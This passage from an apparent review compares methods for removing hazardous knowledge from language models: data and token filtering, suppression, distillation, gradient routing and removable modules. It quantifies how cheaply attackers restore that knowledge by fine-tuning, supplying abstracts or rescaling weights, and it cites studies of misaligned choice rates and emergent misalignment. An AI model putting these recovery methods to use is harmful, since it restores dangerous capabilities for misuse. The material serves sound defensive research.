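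Filtering gives much less protection when the missing data is publicly available. Maiwald and colleagues studied models that learn from protein sequences instead of text, and kept all viral proteins out of the training data. The filtered models became worse at predicting viral proteins and stayed about as good at predicting others. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences, taken from public databases, restored almost all of the lost performance. For the largest model, with three billion weights, this cost between $47 and $79. By the usual rule of thumb for training computation, it used less than half a percent of the computation needed to pretrain the model. Larger models did need more computation to recover, from less than 0.04 × 10¹⁸ operations for the two smallest to between 14 and 24 × 10¹⁸ for the largest.

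An attacker who has the right documents may not need to train the model. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions, each of which a non-expert could easily answer after reading a particular paper's abstract. Their filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. Adding representation rerouting to a filtered model prevented this, but no model withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied abstract. The questions mostly test reading, so the results don't show that a filtered model could plan a project from a set of papers, but they do suggest that filtering protects mainly against people who don't know which papers to look for.

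### Finer filters and active suppression

Dangerous information often appears in otherwise harmless documents, so removing whole documents either misses some of it or discards useful text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, instead removed individual tokens, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They replaced medical tokens with a "hidden" marker and didn't train the model to predict them. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 7,000 times less computation. Removing whole documents reduced the effective computation for medical text only about 30-fold.

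The differences were much smaller under attack. The token-filtered model needed 13 times as many tokens of medical fine-tuning as a model trained with RMU to catch up with an unfiltered model, and the document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as many.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the discarded documents after every 50 steps of ordinary pretraining on filtered data. They then fine-tuned each finished model on medical articles from PubMed, a research database, until it predicted such articles as well as an unfiltered model did. The table shows how many million tokens this took.

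| Model size (weights) | Document filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Token filtering | Document filtering and suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

With suppression, the largest model needed 20 times as much training to recover the capability, and its ability to predict general text hardly changed. But recovery still took only 2.09 million tokens, or 0.01% of the pretraining data. A data-centre GPU could process that many tokens in about a minute.

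The figures for document filtering look even worse. A hundred thousand tokens is about the length of a novel, which is too little text to teach medicine, so the fine-tuned model had probably learned mainly how PubMed articles are written. The unfiltered model had trained on educational web pages, so it wasn't especially good at PubMed's style either, and matching that model may have required little medical knowledge. On medical questions, the suppressed model was still behind the document-filtered one at the end of a longer attack, although it no longer had an advantage over the token-filtered one.

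The suppressed models learned medicine more slowly than models that had merely read little about it, so ignorance can't fully explain their slowness. The scrubbed copies of BERT-Tiny showed the same pattern, and an attacker could remove most of their resistance by rescaling the weights. Glarou and Jaggi chose the fastest learning rate for each attack but didn't try every way of modifying the model, so rescaling is worth testing on the suppressed models too.

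### Distilling an unlearned model

Filtering doesn't help a developer whose model has already been trained on unfiltered data. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) found a way to get much of the benefit of filtering after training, and their first experiment shows why it works.

Researchers pretrained a model with 100 million weights on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's predictions in both languages until the two behaved almost identically. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster. A third model, which started from random weights and copied the same predictions, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The bilingual model's weights therefore still held something useful for Korean after its outputs had changed.

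Distillation trains a new model (the student) to match the predictions of an existing one (the teacher). If the teacher has been through unlearning, its predictions show little of the unwanted skill, so a student that starts from random weights learns the wanted skills without picking up whatever is still hidden in the teacher's weights. Lee and colleagues tried this with three unlearning methods, including RMU, on Korean and on multiplication and division. Distillation made the unlearning last longer in every case. It helped least when the unlearning had gone badly, as with RMU on arithmetic, where the teacher could still do some multiplication and had lost some of its addition.

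Training a new student is expensive, so they also tried starting from a damaged copy of the teacher. If θ is the teacher's weights and N is random noise, the student starts from

(1 − α)θ + αβN

where α sets how much of the teacher to discard and β sets the strength of the noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.5 and a noise value of −0.2 give 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.188. Distillation then repairs the student until it has at least 95% of the teacher's performance on the wanted skills, or until the training data runs out.

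Increasing α made the capability harder to relearn but increased the computation needed for the repair. Resistance to relearning rose roughly in proportion to computation for Korean, but improved little for arithmetic until α reached about 0.55. At the strongest setting, the student was as resistant as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data and took 60–80% as much computation. The developer also had to label only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires a decision about every document. The noise mattered less than the shrinking, and the method also worked with β set to zero.

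For a large model, 60–80% of the cost of retraining is still an enormous sum. But developers often distil large models into smaller ones anyway, and applying unlearning to the large model first would add little to the cost. The evidence on existing models is weaker. Lee and colleagues applied a mild version of the method (α = 0.25) to Gemma 2 2B, using a dataset only 0.015% of the size of its pretraining data. This made hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge harder to relearn, but lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by nearly five points, and other methods achieved a similar balance. They attribute these results to the short distillation, which is plausible but untested.

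### Confining a capability to parts that can be deleted

A developer may want a model that knows virology for approved laboratories and one that doesn't for everyone else. In *Gradient Routing* (2024), Alex Cloud and colleagues proposed a way to get both from one training run. During pretraining, text on a chosen subject updates only a reserved part of the network, and the developer later deletes that part to produce the model for everyone else.

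Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improved the method. Their version treats text according to its label:

- On text labelled as dangerous, the whole model makes predictions, but only the reserved weights change.
- On text labelled as safe, the reserved weights are switched off, so the rest of the model learns to manage without them.
- On unlabelled text, everything trains as usual.

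They trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and reserved less than 4% of the units in each layer for biology, the subject to be removed. They then deleted the reserved part and fine-tuned the model on a mixture of biology and other articles. The model needed 350 steps, with 92 million tokens of biology, to predict biology articles as well as an ordinary model. A model that had never trained on biology or the neighbouring sciences also needed 350 steps, while a model that had unlearned biology through RMU needed 50.

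Biology made up 3.7% of the 3.7 billion training tokens, so recovery took about two thirds as much biology text as the original training set contained, which is nearly as much work as teaching the knowledge in the first place. Glarou and Jaggi's figures may be much smaller partly because of the target. The ordinary model here had trained on the same kind of articles, so an attacker couldn't match it just by picking up their style. Both studies measured how well models predict text, which is only a rough guide to what they can do.

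The main advantage over filtering is that the method tolerates labelling mistakes. In a smaller experiment with English and Spanish stories, the researchers left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved part, the model performed only as well in Spanish as an ordinary model would after training on 965,000 tokens of it. Once the reserved part begins to specialise in a subject, it seems to absorb most of what the model learns from unlabelled text on that subject. But training took 5–6% more computation to reach the same general performance.

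*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once. They gave a model separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, and trained versions with up to five billion weights. Removing a module had about the same effect as leaving its subject out of the training data. One training run could replace five filtered ones, cutting the computation to a fifth. Models with a module removed were about as hard to retrain in the missing subject as filtered models, although the test used only half a million tokens. Roland and colleagues expect that retraining on more tokens would partly restore the capability, as it would in a filtered model.

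This arrangement also partly addresses the objection that developers need to be able to undo their own changes. A developer who keeps the deleted module can restore the capability immediately without retraining, while someone with only the published weights has to train the model to regain it.

### From knowledge to refusal

These methods work for subjects that a model can do without. But a model that refuses a harmful request could usually comply, using the same ability that lets it follow ordinary instructions. A developer can't leave that ability out and still have a useful assistant.

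O'Brien and colleagues similarly suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of the training documents, but not for tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to help with harm, which don't need precise knowledge. When they attacked models that another team had pretrained without harmful text, those models were not consistently harder to retrain than unfiltered ones.

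Other researchers therefore add safety material to pretraining. For *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), Sam, Goyal and colleagues rewrote harmful web pages to explain the danger and turned the worst into requests followed by refusals. They trained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens, introducing this material at the start, after 20% or 60% of training, or never. Before any further training, the least safe model was the one trained only on safe text, without the added material. Introducing the material after 20% of training worked well before and after a harmless fine-tune on maths problems. But the study concentrated on harmless fine-tuning and jailbreaks, not on attackers who train a model on harmful answers. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) also moves safety training into pretraining, on the grounds that later training is shallow and tends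 to wear off.

Tice and colleagues' work on documents about well-behaved AI systems gives more reason for doubt. Adding such documents reduced misaligned choices far more than removing existing discussion of AI, which lowered the rate only from 45% to 31%. The reduction persisted after harmless fine-tuning, but adding the documents didn't prevent emergent misalignment.

They also found that a developer could add the documents very late. In one comparison after post-training, models that had seen them throughout pretraining chose the misaligned option 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for models that had seen them only in an extra billion tokens at the end. This is convenient for developers, but it also suggests that the effect may not be durable. If a billion tokens can give a finished base model a good disposition, a similar amount of opposite material might give it a bad one. Documents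 about misbehaving AI did have a larger effect on the base models when added late.

Routing might work for some unwanted behaviour. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies it to models with eight billion weights during reinforcement learning and 32 billion during supervised fine-tuning. But to make refusal permanent this way, a developer would have to confine harmful compliance to one part of the model and harmless compliance to another, and the two probably share most of their mechanisms.

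It may be better to combine data filtering with refusal training. Rathi and Radford trained their token-filtered model to refuse medical questions. It refused them twice as often as an unfiltered model given the same training, and it refused ordinary requests no more often. A developer can therefore train a model to refuse questions on a subject even after filtering that subject out of its training data. An attacker might still remove the refusals with little effort, but the model would then give poor answers on that subject.

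### What the developer pays and what the attacker pays

The methods differ greatly in cost to the developer. The figures for reversal come from different models and tests, so they can't be used to rank the methods.

| Approach | Extra cost to the developer | Effort needed to reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering (O'Brien and colleagues) | Less than 1% of training computation | Up to 305 million tokens, about $50 plus the cost of the data |
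| Filtering and suppression (Glarou and Jaggi) | One extra step in 50, as well as filtering | 2.09 million tokens, 20 times as many as for filtering alone |
| Distillation into damaged weights (Lee and colleagues) | 60–80% of the computation of retraining | About the same as for a model retrained on filtered data |
| Routing to reserved weights (Shilov and colleagues) | 5–6% more computation | 92 million tokens, 7 times as many as for RMU |
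| Removable modules (Roland and colleagues) | About the computation of one ordinary training run for five versions | About the same as for filtering, in a small attack |
| Documents about well-behaved AI (Tice and colleagues) | About 1% more text and 2–4 points on general tests | Unknown for deliberate attacks |

Most of the small percentages apply only if the developer acts before or during pretraining. A developer who filters the data after the model is finished has to train it again. Tice and colleagues put one training run of a 6.9-billion-parameter model at about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours, which costs $80,000 at the hourly price Maiwald and colleagues use.

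At that price, a filter that adds less than 1% costs the developer up to $800, while the attacker spends about $50 on computing. The filter is still good value if the attacker also has to spend tens of thousands of dollars on data. If the subject's literature is free and easy to find, the attacker avoids that expense, and one person who retrains the model can publish the result for everyone else.
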